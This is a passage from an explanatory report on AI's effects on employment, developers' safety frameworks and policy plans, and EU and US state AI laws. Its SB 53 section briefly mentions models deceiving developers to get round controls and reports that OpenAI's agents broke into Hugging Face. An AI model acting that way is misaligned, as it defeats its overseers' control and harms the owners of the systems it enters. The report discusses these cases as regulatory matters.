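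The June edition also linked usage to a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job, slightly below the usual yearly rate of job loss in the United States. Of that 10%, 38% gave AI as a reason. Respondents worried more about others, and over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing their job.

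Respondents who delegated the most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and prospects. That may be because enthusiasts delegate more, though Anthropic found much the same pattern after allowing for how long people had used Claude. The sample is a larger problem, because about 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, and a survey of regular Claude users is bound to miss many people who were unable to get hired.

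### How model work compares with a professional's

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measures models' ability to do professional tasks rather than how people use them. The tasks are drawn from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Experts compare a model's finished work with a professional's, without knowing which is which.

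The best models of 2025 matched or beat the professional nearly half the time, and scores were rising roughly linearly. Those models are now several generations old, so current ones would probably do considerably better. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that models did better with more context and more time to reason, and that a model with human oversight could do the tasks faster and more cheaply than an unaided expert.

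GDPval is much closer to office work than an exam is, but each task comes with its instructions already written. In a real job, somebody has to find out what the client wants and take responsibility for the result. The share of wins also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. If a model does nine reports out of ten as well as an accountant and makes a ruinous mistake in the tenth, the firm still has to pay someone to check all ten.

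### Use, ability and the loss of a job

Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), an article on the January edition of the Index, reported that AI was mostly helping people do their jobs "instead of putting people out of work". The Index supports the first claim but cannot support the second, because it counts conversations, not employees. If Claude helps one worker do the work of two, the firm may leave the other post empty. A worker whose task is fully automated may also keep their job, if they have plenty of other work.

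A model's ability doesn't determine its effect on jobs either, since a firm may leave a capable model unused or use one that often fails. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that in the January edition, Claude succeeded at about 60% of API tasks that would take a person under an hour, but only 45% of those that would take over five hours. After allowing for failures, Anthropic cut its estimate of what AI could add to yearly US productivity growth from 1.8 percentage points to between 1.0 and 1.2. Also allowing for essential tasks that AI cannot speed up lowered the estimate to between 0.6 and 0.8. The data came from November 2025, before the release of Opus 4.5, so the failure rates are out of date, but estimates still need to account for failures and bottlenecks.

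Even when AI raises productivity, its effect on the number of jobs depends on demand. Suppose AI halves the time needed to translate a document. If clients order the same number of documents, translators have half as much work. If lower prices bring in 50% more orders, they have 75% as much (1.5 × 0.5), and if orders double, they have as much as before. Neither the Index nor GDPval measures orders, so researchers have to count workers to find out what happened to jobs.

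### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). It used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. The economists ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could plausibly speed up or take over, divided them into five groups, and followed employment in each from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026.

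Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group of occupations grew by about 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

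Firms mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more. Separations among young workers fell at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. Base pay hardly diverged between the two groups, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's Economic Index to separate jobs in which people use Claude mainly to automate tasks from those in which they mainly work alongside it. Employment of young workers fell in jobs where automation was common, and the link weakened steadily with age. Heavy collaborative use was not associated with such a fall. This is the best evidence in the study that AI plays a part, because there is no obvious reason a general slump in office hiring would follow how people use Claude. But it relies on Claude's own labelling of conversations as automated or collaborative.

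Other findings weaken the case that AI caused the decline. Exposed occupations boomed in the pandemic and have since fallen 30 points relative to the least exposed, but about 13 of those points only reverse the boom. Adjusting for education makes a bigger difference. When the economists compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs shrinks from 18% to 9%. The smaller figure is a better estimate of AI's effect if the pandemic damaged graduates' training. But if AI is good at what universities teach, controlling for education removes part of that effect.

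ADP's clients also overrepresent large firms and exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in a large national survey, which is small enough to be due to chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the gaps are 23 and 21 points. They disagree mainly about education, health care and public administration. The finding is therefore better supported for office jobs in business than for the economy as a whole.

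In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as patterns, not as estimates of what AI has caused. Newspaper accounts of the 19% figure often omit this, and often omit that the figure compares two groups. It does not mean that 19% of young people lost their jobs.

### Why total unemployment hardly moves

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* shows that workers aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4% of the jobs in ADP's sample in November 2022, and that about 57% of these workers were in the two most exposed groups of jobs. The table gives the changes since then for every 1,000 jobs that existed at that time. The last column shows what would have happened if young workers in exposed jobs had kept pace.

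| Workers | November 2022 | June 2026 | June 2026 without the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, more exposed jobs | 42 | 38 | 46 |
| Aged 22–25, less exposed jobs | 32 | 35 | 35 |
| All other ages | 926 | 987 | 987 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,060 | 1,069 |

(The rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.) A 19% gap for one group is about nine jobs in every 1,000, while total employment grew by 60. If everyone who missed out had become unemployed, the unemployment rate would have risen by slightly less than one percentage point. But many of them took other work, stayed in education or stopped looking, and only people looking for work count as unemployed.

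The gap also widens when young people take other work. If 100 young people were headed for exposed jobs and 100 for other jobs, but ten people who would have been programmers became care workers instead, the groups would stand at 90 and 110. The first group would be 18% smaller than the second, although nobody would be out of work. Those ten may well be worse off, with lower pay and a degree they don't use. But part of the 19% gap could reflect people starting different careers rather than a shortage of jobs.

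This is why Wu's September 2026 finding that unemployment among recent graduates had not spiked is compatible with the Stanford result. Wu's finding is evidence, though, against the idea that large numbers of graduates cannot find any work.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that economists have blamed AI for the effects of working from home. Beginners need supervision and learn by watching colleagues. Both are harder at a distance, so a firm that goes remote has reason to prefer experienced staff. The same jobs tend to be open to AI and to remote work. Lambert and Schindler rank occupations by how open they are to each and put the match between the two rankings at 0.77, where 1 would mean they were identical.

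Lambert and Schindler assembled records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Taken separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025, comparing occupations two standard deviations apart in exposure. When the researchers put both in the same model, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that had actually offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors.

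The timing supports their case. Deming (2026) points out in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring began to drop in early 2022, and that the junior share was already about five points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT was released. Temple University (2026) describes a study by the economist Joshua Mask that found lower pay for new workers in jobs suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI.

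Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the idea on their own data and got a different answer. Allowing for remote work reduced their 18% gap only to 15%. Among jobs that people cannot do from home, young workers also fared worse in the more exposed ones, which include bank teller, receptionist and office clerk. This second test is good because the two explanations predict different outcomes for these exposed jobs, but there are few of them, and online banking was replacing tellers well before ChatGPT.

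The two teams also measured different things. The Stanford team counted young people in work, while Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of new hires, which can fall when firms hire more senior people, even if they hire as many juniors as before. Lambert and Schindler's data stop in 2025, and they say their results do not rule out strong effects of AI. Most firms and jobs that could go remote had done so by 2022, so the gap's further widening up to June 2026 is somewhat more consistent with AI than with remote work, though firms may take years to change whom they hire after going remote.

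Fortune (2026) reports that critics challenged the Stanford study as soon as its first version appeared. Rising interest rates were another early possible explanation, since they began to climb a few months before ChatGPT came out. They now look like the weakest of the rival explanations, because controlling for them leaves the gap almost unchanged. Remote work probably accounts for some of the early decline, and AI for more of what has happened since 2024. The dashboard's notes are consistent with this. With the broadest set of controls, the fall in exposed jobs becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and the earlier declines probably had other causes.

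### Amodei's forecast against the record

Amodei's five-year forecast runs until May 2030, so it can't yet be called wrong. He was warning about what more capable models might do, and the payroll data mostly reflect older ones. But the data so far are well behind his forecast. The Stanford gap widened by four points in the 11 months to June 2026. At that pace it would reach about 36% by May 2030, well short of the half he warned of, even if AI were responsible for all of it. His unemployment figure would require job losses among experienced workers, which have not begun.

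Anthropic's own economists are more guarded. Their *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the US economy of 2030 at different speeds of progress. If economic growth is no more than about twice its normal rate, unemployment stays "within the historical range", and wages hold steady or rise depending on the industry. US unemployment briefly reached almost 15% in 2020, so that range may still include considerable hardship. Knowledge workers' pay and job prospects suffer only if growth is faster than any in economic history. Amodei's warning therefore fits the fastest scenarios, and the less likely those are, the less weight it deserves.

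Anthropic has also published figures on its own staff, whose work AI has changed about as much as anyone's. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior positions had become a smaller share of its technical hiring. By August, AI agents working interactively with staff ran for six hours for every hour an employee worked. Code per person and sales per representative rose. Human attention became the bottleneck, because even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

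This looks like a small version of the Stanford result, with more output and fewer openings for beginners. But a smaller share of junior posts does not necessarily mean fewer of them. Anthropic is also unlike most companies, because its staff know Claude unusually well and it has a strong incentive to show that Claude makes people productive. Its hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy than on technical knowledge, and judgement is the quality beginners have had the least chance to develop.

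### Early signs of a shock, or slow adoption

People who expect a large shock can argue that it would start like this, with beginners affected first, because employers find it cheaper and less unpleasant to stop hiring than to dismiss people. Total employment would look healthy until late. The decline is steepest in the states where people use Claude most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a California study with tentative evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs, which would go beyond a hiring freeze.

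One reason to expect limited effects on jobs is that firms adopt new tools slowly. In the US Census Bureau's survey, about 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026. At half a point a month, half of all firms would use it by early 2031, although adoption rarely grows at a constant rate. The survey counts a corner shop and a bank as one firm each, and AI use is more common among US workers, close to 50% of whom use it according to other surveys. But use alone may change little. Lambert and Schindler cite Danish research by Humlum and Vestergaard, who linked surveys on AI use to official employment records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

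The limited reading fits the economy as a whole better up to mid-2026, though the early-shock reading fits beginners in office jobs better. Neither supports a confident forecast for 2028. The Danish result covers a period when models could handle only short tasks, and today's models can handle far longer ones. But firms have so far changed much more slowly than the models have.

A large shock should show up next among somewhat older workers, and in dismissals as well as hiring. The Stanford dashboard, last updated on 21 October 2026, shows mixed signs. It reports faint evidence of the same pattern in workers up to age 34, but the youngest group diverged more slowly over the past year than before. Since ChatGPT's release, employment of young men had grown 5.2 points a year more slowly in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed. Over the past year, that gap was 4.2 points. For young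 women, it fell from 5.8 points to 1.8, mainly because the least exposed jobs had begun to shrink for them too.

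## Jobs: what companies and governments plan to do

None of the developers' safety frameworks described so far has a threshold for labour disruption. OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards if a model could help cause a cyberattack costing hundreds of billions of dollars, but not if it could help cause the same amount in lost wages. Anthropic has come closest to filling this gap, with a plan for what governments should do as unemployment rises.

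### Do job losses meet OpenAI's criteria?

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. Labour disruption fits some of them much better than others:

| Criterion | Does labour disruption meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | A firm can buy a model's work instead of hiring |
| Measurable | Probably not | Tests of a model's abilities do not predict how many jobs firms will cut |
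| Severe | Yes, if lost wages count as damage | Losses could reach hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Net new | Mostly | The tools of 2021 could not do such varied office work so cheaply |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Not instantaneous, possibly irremediable | Losses build up slowly, but the remedies may not work at scale |

A hypothetical example shows how severe job losses could be. If 5 million Americans, about 3% of the labour force, each lost a $60,000 job and spent a year out of work, they would lose $300 billion in wages. Employers and customers would gain part of that money, so an economist might call much of the loss a transfer rather than damage. But a ransom paid to hackers is also a transfer, and most people would count it as part of the cost of an attack. OpenAI doesn't say whether it subtracts such gains from the damage.

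Of OpenAI's criteria, job loss most clearly fails measurability. OpenAI wants tests that closely track the potential for harm, but a test of ability such as GDPval cannot predict adoption or demand. Two countries could use the same model and end up with very different unemployment rates.

Slow job losses that governments can soften would probably fail the fifth criterion too. But Anthropic (2026) warns in its Economic Policy Framework that if AI can substitute for most human labour, retraining, job matching and help with moving may not restore full employment. The case for leaving jobs out therefore weakens as losses become faster and more widespread.

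Mowshowitz accepts part of the reasoning behind this criterion in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. If society can deal with a harm after it starts, he writes, that is a good reason to leave that harm out. But he worries that OpenAI will put off dealing with risks that are not yet dangerous enough until it is too late. He was writing about persuasion, but the same worry applies to jobs, because a government cannot rebuild its benefit system during a wave of claims.

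Leaving jobs out of decisions about release makes sense, because if one company withheld a model to protect jobs, employers would buy a rival's. But OpenAI's thresholds can also trigger work on public policy. When a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI plans to contribute to better policies and tools for cyberdefence, and at Critical in biology it plans to contribute to pandemic preparedness. A labour threshold could similarly require the company to publish a forecast and warn governments once a model matched professionals on a set share of tasks, while still allowing it to sell the model.

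OpenAI could also have made labour disruption a Research Category, the group for risks it cannot yet measure well. Leaving it out of both groups looks convenient, because a threshold for labour disruption would amount to a warning about the company's own goal. OpenAI's charter defines that goal, artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

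### Anthropic's plan for three levels of unemployment

Anthropic began with small research grants. Its Economic Futures Program, launched in June 2025, offered up to $50,000 for each study of AI's economic effects. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact*, reported that the company planned 20 to 50 grants, so the total could not exceed $2.5 million. Anthropic committed $10 million to expanding the programme that autumn and $200 million to a new research fund in June 2026.

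Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) explains how the company will spend the larger sum. Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million because the company found many small grants hard to manage. At that size, the fund could support roughly 7 to 40 projects. One suggestion is a "fire drill", in which a state rapidly expands selected programmes for job seekers. This would be a useful test because a programme that works for a few hundred people may fail when a few hundred thousand need it.

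The company's policy ideas developed alongside the research. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025), published that October, sorted nine ideas by how severe the disruption might be. Most came from outside economists and policy experts, and Anthropic did not present them as its own positions. In June 2026, it published recommendations of its own, and Dario Amodei argued in an essay that the government should promise support to people whom AI harms financially, according to Fortune (2026). The new framework has three tiers:

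| Tier | US unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5% | Investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy staff |
| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for the worst-hit industries, monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out or who cannot find a first job |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, new taxes, possibly a basic income and public wealth funds, more paid work in care and education |

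At Tier 2, Anthropic would also support regulations and incentives to control how fast firms displace workers, provided they apply to every firm. This is the closest these companies' documents come to a labour threshold, but Anthropic would leave action to governments and makes no promise about its own releases. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* treats dangerous capabilities more strictly, pairing the economic plan with a second framework under which a government could block a dangerous model.

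The unemployment rate is slow to show harm to workers, and the employment gap that the Stanford economists found among young workers has hardly changed it. Anthropic suggests that governments also watch wages, underemployment and the share of people in the labour force, but it gives no figures for them. The gap among young workers, the best-documented harm so far, would therefore leave the United States in Tier 1. Monthly payments for people who cannot find a first job begin only in Tier 2.

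The boundary of Tier 3 is also unclear. US unemployment reached almost 15% in 2020 and about 25% in 1933, and Anthropic does not specify which peak it means. The difference between the two rates is about 17 million people in today's labour force.

### OpenAI's training plans

OpenAI has focused more on helping people use AI at work. In September 2025, it announced plans to certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030 and to build a jobs platform that uses AI to match workers with employers. A certificate may well help the person who holds it, but if ten people apply for one opening, it only affects which of them gets the job. The plan also benefits OpenAI commercially, because people trained on its products are likely to keep using them.

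OpenAI's nonprofit parent has far more money than it has so far assigned to jobs. Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, said that the nonprofit's planned stake in the business would exceed $100 billion. He also announced $50 million in grants, or 0.05% of that sum, for three purposes, including economic opportunity. In April 2026, OpenAI published broader industrial-policy proposals, including a public wealth fund and trials of a 32-hour week at full pay.

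### Anthropic's public benefit fund

On 18 October 2026, Anthropic also committed 5% of its stock to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholders' approval. According to Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, Amodei soon replied to a critic, Nathan Calvin, by citing the contribution as one of the costly things Anthropic had done for the public good.

According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, which lets it make payments that an ordinary charity could not. It might donate to nonprofits or directly pay particular groups of people, such as workers affected by AI. Anthropic will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. The board may add another 2% of Anthropic's stock each time the company's value rises by half.

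Infobae's *Los siete fundadores de Anthropic tendrán la mitad de los votos* (2026) puts the initial 5% at 846,840,960 shares and reports that each 50% rise is measured from the previous milestone. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, relaying TechCrunch, put the shares' value at about $80 billion after Anthropic went public in November at $83 a share. The first milestone is $124.50, so the next two would be about $187 and $280. If the price rose tenfold, it would pass five milestones. Each can add 2 percentage points, so the fund could hold 15% of the company if the board approved every addition.

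Shares suit this purpose because they should gain value when workers lose income. But a rival's model could replace the workers while Anthropic's share price fell. The fund is also small compared with a large shock. Divided among the 5 million people in the earlier example, $80 billion would give each person a single payment of $16,000, about a quarter of a year's lost pay. Selling so many shares would probably also lower their price.

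Workers have no claim on any of the money in Anthropic's public benefit fund. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* reports that Anthropic had not yet explained how it would govern the fund, and that Elon Musk recommended giving the shares directly to the public. UA.News describes the $200 million for research on workers as the fund's first commitment, but Anthropic had promised that money four months before it announced the fund. The fund's effect on jobs therefore depends almost entirely on decisions the company has yet to make.

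### How the main policies would work

Companies, economists and politicians mostly discuss the same few policies, which differ in who pays and when they would start:

| Policy | Who would pay | What would start the support |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Government, perhaps by moving money from college subsidies | Nothing further, since Anthropic recommends it now |
| Wage insurance | Government | A worker losing a job and accepting one with lower pay |
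| Taxes on AI use or capital | AI companies, their customers or shareholders | Very high unemployment, in Anthropic's plan |
| Public wealth fund | Taxpayers, or the shareholders of AI companies | Very high unemployment, in Anthropic's plan |
| Shorter hours | Employers, workers or government, depending on who covers the lost pay | No agreed trigger |

**Retraining.** Anthropic describes a proposal for the US government to give employers $10,000 a year for each formal trainee. Another would change the tax code, which lets firms deduct the cost of an AI system immediately but restricts deductions for training. Anthropic calls the evidence on traditional government retraining mixed, but shorter courses tied to particular employers and industries have raised participants' incomes significantly. Those courses prepare people for jobs that employers are struggling to fill, so they would help less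 if AI reduced hiring in many occupations at once.

The proposed sums are also modest. An Automation Adjustment Assistance programme, modelled on US aid for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade, would start at about $700 million a year, or $140 each if spread across 5 million displaced workers. The budget could grow with displacement, possibly funded by taxes on the AI revenue of very large companies.

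**Wage insurance** temporarily covers part of the difference when someone takes a job that pays less than their last one. If someone who earned $60,000 takes a job at $40,000, a scheme that covers half the difference adds $10,000 a year. This rewards people for accepting work early instead of waiting for a job as good as the last one. According to Anthropic, a US programme raised employment enough to pay for itself through higher income tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits, but studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

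People who cannot find a new job need unemployment insurance, because wage insurance doesn't help them. Anthropic wants longer benefits to begin automatically when unemployment is high, so that workers don't have to wait for Congress to act. It cites evidence that extended benefits in the last two US recessions helped families keep up essential spending and did little to discourage job searches. Both kinds of insurance generally require a previous job, so neither does much for graduates who haven't found a first job.

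**Taxes on AI use or capital.** A government could tax the tokens a model produces, the computers it runs on, or the resulting profits. In a hypothetical case, a firm replaces a clerk who earned $60,000 a year with model use that costs $6,000. If the clerk's pay was taxed at 25%, the government loses $15,000 a year. A 50% tax on tokens would recover only $3,000, and the model would still be far cheaper than the clerk. It would take a 900% tax to make them cost the same. A 21% tax on the $54,000 the firm saves would raise about $11,000, but only if the firm kept the savings as profit. If it lowered its prices instead, a tax on consumption would raise more.

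A token tax would therefore raise money but do little to protect jobs like the clerk's. It would also make harmless uses more expensive. In the October 2025 paper, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest that a token tax might work while people still account for most consumption, and that taxes on computing hardware might be more effective if AI systems became major consumers. No large programme has tested either tax, and Anthropic concedes that nobody has good evidence on who would end up paying.

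A **public wealth fund** holds shares for a government, which spends the returns on public services or pays them to citizens. The best-known precedent is Alaska's fund, which has used oil income to pay residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Economists who studied it found no fall in overall employment, though more people worked part-time. A national fund would have to be enormous to replace wages. If it held $1 trillion and paid out 4% a year, each American would receive about $120 a year.

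Anthropic's plan for investment accounts would give individuals their own shares, starting before unemployment rises. The main difficulty is that the accounts need time to grow. At a return of 6% a year, $1,000 grows to about $2,850 in 18 years but only $1,190 in three. The accounts could help today's infants but would do little for an office worker who loses a job in 2029. Anthropic says they must be paired with income support.

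**Shorter hours.** Cutting the week from 40 hours to 32 would keep everyone employed if AI took over a fifth of everyone's tasks. But AI tends to take over most of some jobs and little of others, and shortening nurses' hours doesn't create work that a former translator can do. Keeping weekly pay the same would also raise hourly labor costs by 25%, which employers can absorb only if output per hour rises.

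France cut its standard week from 39 hours to 35 around 2000, and economists still disagree about whether this created jobs. Other governments have paid part of employees' wages when firms cut their hours during recessions. Research that Anthropic cites found that these subsidies can preserve jobs during a temporary shock but also prop up unproductive firms. If demand for a kind of work has fallen permanently, the subsidy mostly delays the job loss, though the delay may still help someone close to retirement.

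### What governments have done

Public measures so far deal mainly with how employers use AI and what they must report. In September 2026, California banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. The ban protects workers from unexplained automated judgements, such as a dismissal based on a faulty productivity score, but a manager can still replace a whole department with a model because a person makes that decision.

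New York has a commission examining AI's effects on the workforce. Since March 2025, the state has also asked firms that file notices of mass layoffs whether automation played a part. In November 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor both layoffs caused by AI and jobs left unfilled because of it. Counting unfilled jobs matters because, in the Stanford data, firms reduced employment of young workers mostly by hiring less.

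Such reports depend on the reasons firms choose to give for layoffs. A company with falling sales may blame AI to appear modern, while one that fears bad publicity may give another reason even when AI was the cause. Jobs that firms decide not to fill are even harder to count, because a manager who never asks for a new employee leaves no record. Regular figures on hiring by occupation and on firms' use of AI would be more reliable, because nobody would have to guess why a particular job disappeared.

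The US government has begun, on a small scale, to share gains from investment by funding new accounts for children at birth. It has done less to prepare for a sudden rise in unemployment claims. According to Anthropic, many states' outdated unemployment systems took months to deliver emergency benefit extensions during the pandemic and made billions of dollars in improper payments. Repairing these systems is probably the safest investment on any of these lists, because it would help in the next recession, whatever the cause.

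### Should companies that sell automation design the remedy?

These companies profit from automation and could pay for part of the response, so they have reason to favour remedies that cost them little. Albergotti reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of using safety and regulation to consolidate its power. Its economic proposals partly support the charge. The 2025 paper lists four ideas for nearly all scenarios, including faster approval for data centres and power lines, which Anthropic needs for its business. The paper discusses taxes on tokens and computing for a moderate scenario, but the 2026 framework moves them to Tier 3, where Anthropic is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies".

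The move may have an innocent explanation, since the ideas in the first paper came from other people and there is little evidence on these taxes. Anthropic has written that it is willing to pay its fair share and that such taxes deserve study even though they would reduce its revenue. But if a tax starts only after unemployment passes a historical peak, the company pays nothing under it until then.

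Anthropic's forecasts leave out much of what a government would need to know. Fortune's *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the company's model of the economy in 2030 ignores policy responses and the fall in spending if many people lost their pay. Anthropic discloses these omissions and calls the model a "stark simplification". The model can help people imagine how fast the economy might change, but they cannot use it to compare wage insurance with a token tax.

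Companies argue that they see AI's effect on jobs first. When the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke took up a role at Anthropic, its president, Daniela Amodei, said the company had a "dual responsibility" to understand AI's economic effects and to act on them, according to Anthropic. Developers know what their next models can do, and they can see customers handing whole tasks to AI before any job disappears. If they said nothing until economists had proof, governments would have less time to prepare.

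That is a good reason for companies to share information but a weaker one for them to choose the policies. The clearest evidence of harm to young workers came from a payroll company's records, although Anthropic's usage data helped the Stanford economists interpret it. Most of the remedies also have independent support. Elected officials, candidates and scholars have proposed better unemployment insurance, taxes on tokens and public wealth funds, according to a Brookings overview. The companies therefore exert influence less by inventing remedies than by deciding which ones to study first and how bad conditions must get before the expensive ones begin.

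Anthropic's research fund has the same weakness. Universities and nonprofits will run the studies, but Anthropic will choose among their proposals. An independent panel could choose instead, with Anthropic still providing the money. The experts in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* similarly worry that the company as a whole has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

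Anthropic supports rules that would require AI developers to report how customers use their models and how this affects workers. It already publishes some of this information in its Economic Index, and it could give independent economists regular access to the underlying figures, with customers' identities removed, without waiting for a law.

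## Laws and agreements for developers, 2025 to 2026

Until August 2025, a developer that ignored its own safety framework risked little more than damage to its reputation. The European Union and several American states have since made parts of these frameworks legal requirements, while the US federal government relies on unenforceable agreements. By December 2026, the debate in Washington was about what a national law should contain and whether it should replace the state laws.

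### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, since 2 August 2025. It covers any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

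In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that details how AI developers can comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign the code can show that they comply by following it, and other companies have to show it some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, companies do much of what they had already promised in their own frameworks. Each company defines levels of risk in a framework and states which levels it will accept. Before releasing a model, it sends a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also normally let outside evaluators test the model. If a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, the company must make a first report within two days. If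 somebody dies, it has ten days.

Every signatory of the code must assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories do not have to assess job losses. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework three months before the code appeared, but by signing the code it agreed to assess part of that risk again.

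Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on models and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Each signatory still proposes the level of risk it will accept, but it now has to defend that level to the Commission.

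### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom approved California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a report on it, which can be part of a system card. According to a bill analysis by the California Legislature, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company. They must give employees an anonymous channel for reporting dangers, and they may not punish those who use it.

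California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in that much in about 26 minutes, so the penalty deters companies mainly through the publicity of a lawsuit. The EU could fine the same company $600 million.

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own safety framework but lets it decide what to commit to. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes that a framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" catastrophic risk. A company with a precise, demanding framework is therefore easier to sue than one with a vague framework. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, called the compliance framework a weaker document with no binding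 provisions on internal use. According to thezvi, Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is also meant for legal compliance.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The incidents listed in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) include theft of model weights and loss of control, but these two count only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can also count, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July, so that breach would be reportable only as deception, if at all.

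### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version follows SB 53 closely and also applies to developers with revenue above $500 million. The main differences are a shorter deadline for reporting incidents (72 hours), a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

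Under Illinois's SB 315, independent auditors will examine developers every year from 2028. In California, amendments to SB 53 raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The state took up independent oversight again in 2026 with SB 813, which concerns independent organisations that verify the safety of AI, and AB 1405, which concerns AI auditors.

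Audits would help because, under SB 53, the public mostly has to rely on a company's own account of whether it followed its framework. But an auditor needs a clear standard to check against. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk. An auditor could confirm that the right people met and signed the right reports, but whether the safeguards were good enough would still be a matter of opinion.

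### What counts as a catastrophe

Laws and frameworks differ widely in how much harm they are meant to prevent. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state, European and company rules, warns that small disagreements about definitions have often held up legislation.

In a hypothetical attack, a criminal gang tells an AI agent to encrypt everything it can reach on a hospital group's network and leaves it running unattended for a weekend. Treatment stops, 12 patients die, another 45 are seriously injured, and the damage comes to $300 million.

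| Document | People | Damage | Is the invented attack large enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | Serious harm to property, with no figure | Yes |
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes, with 57 people |
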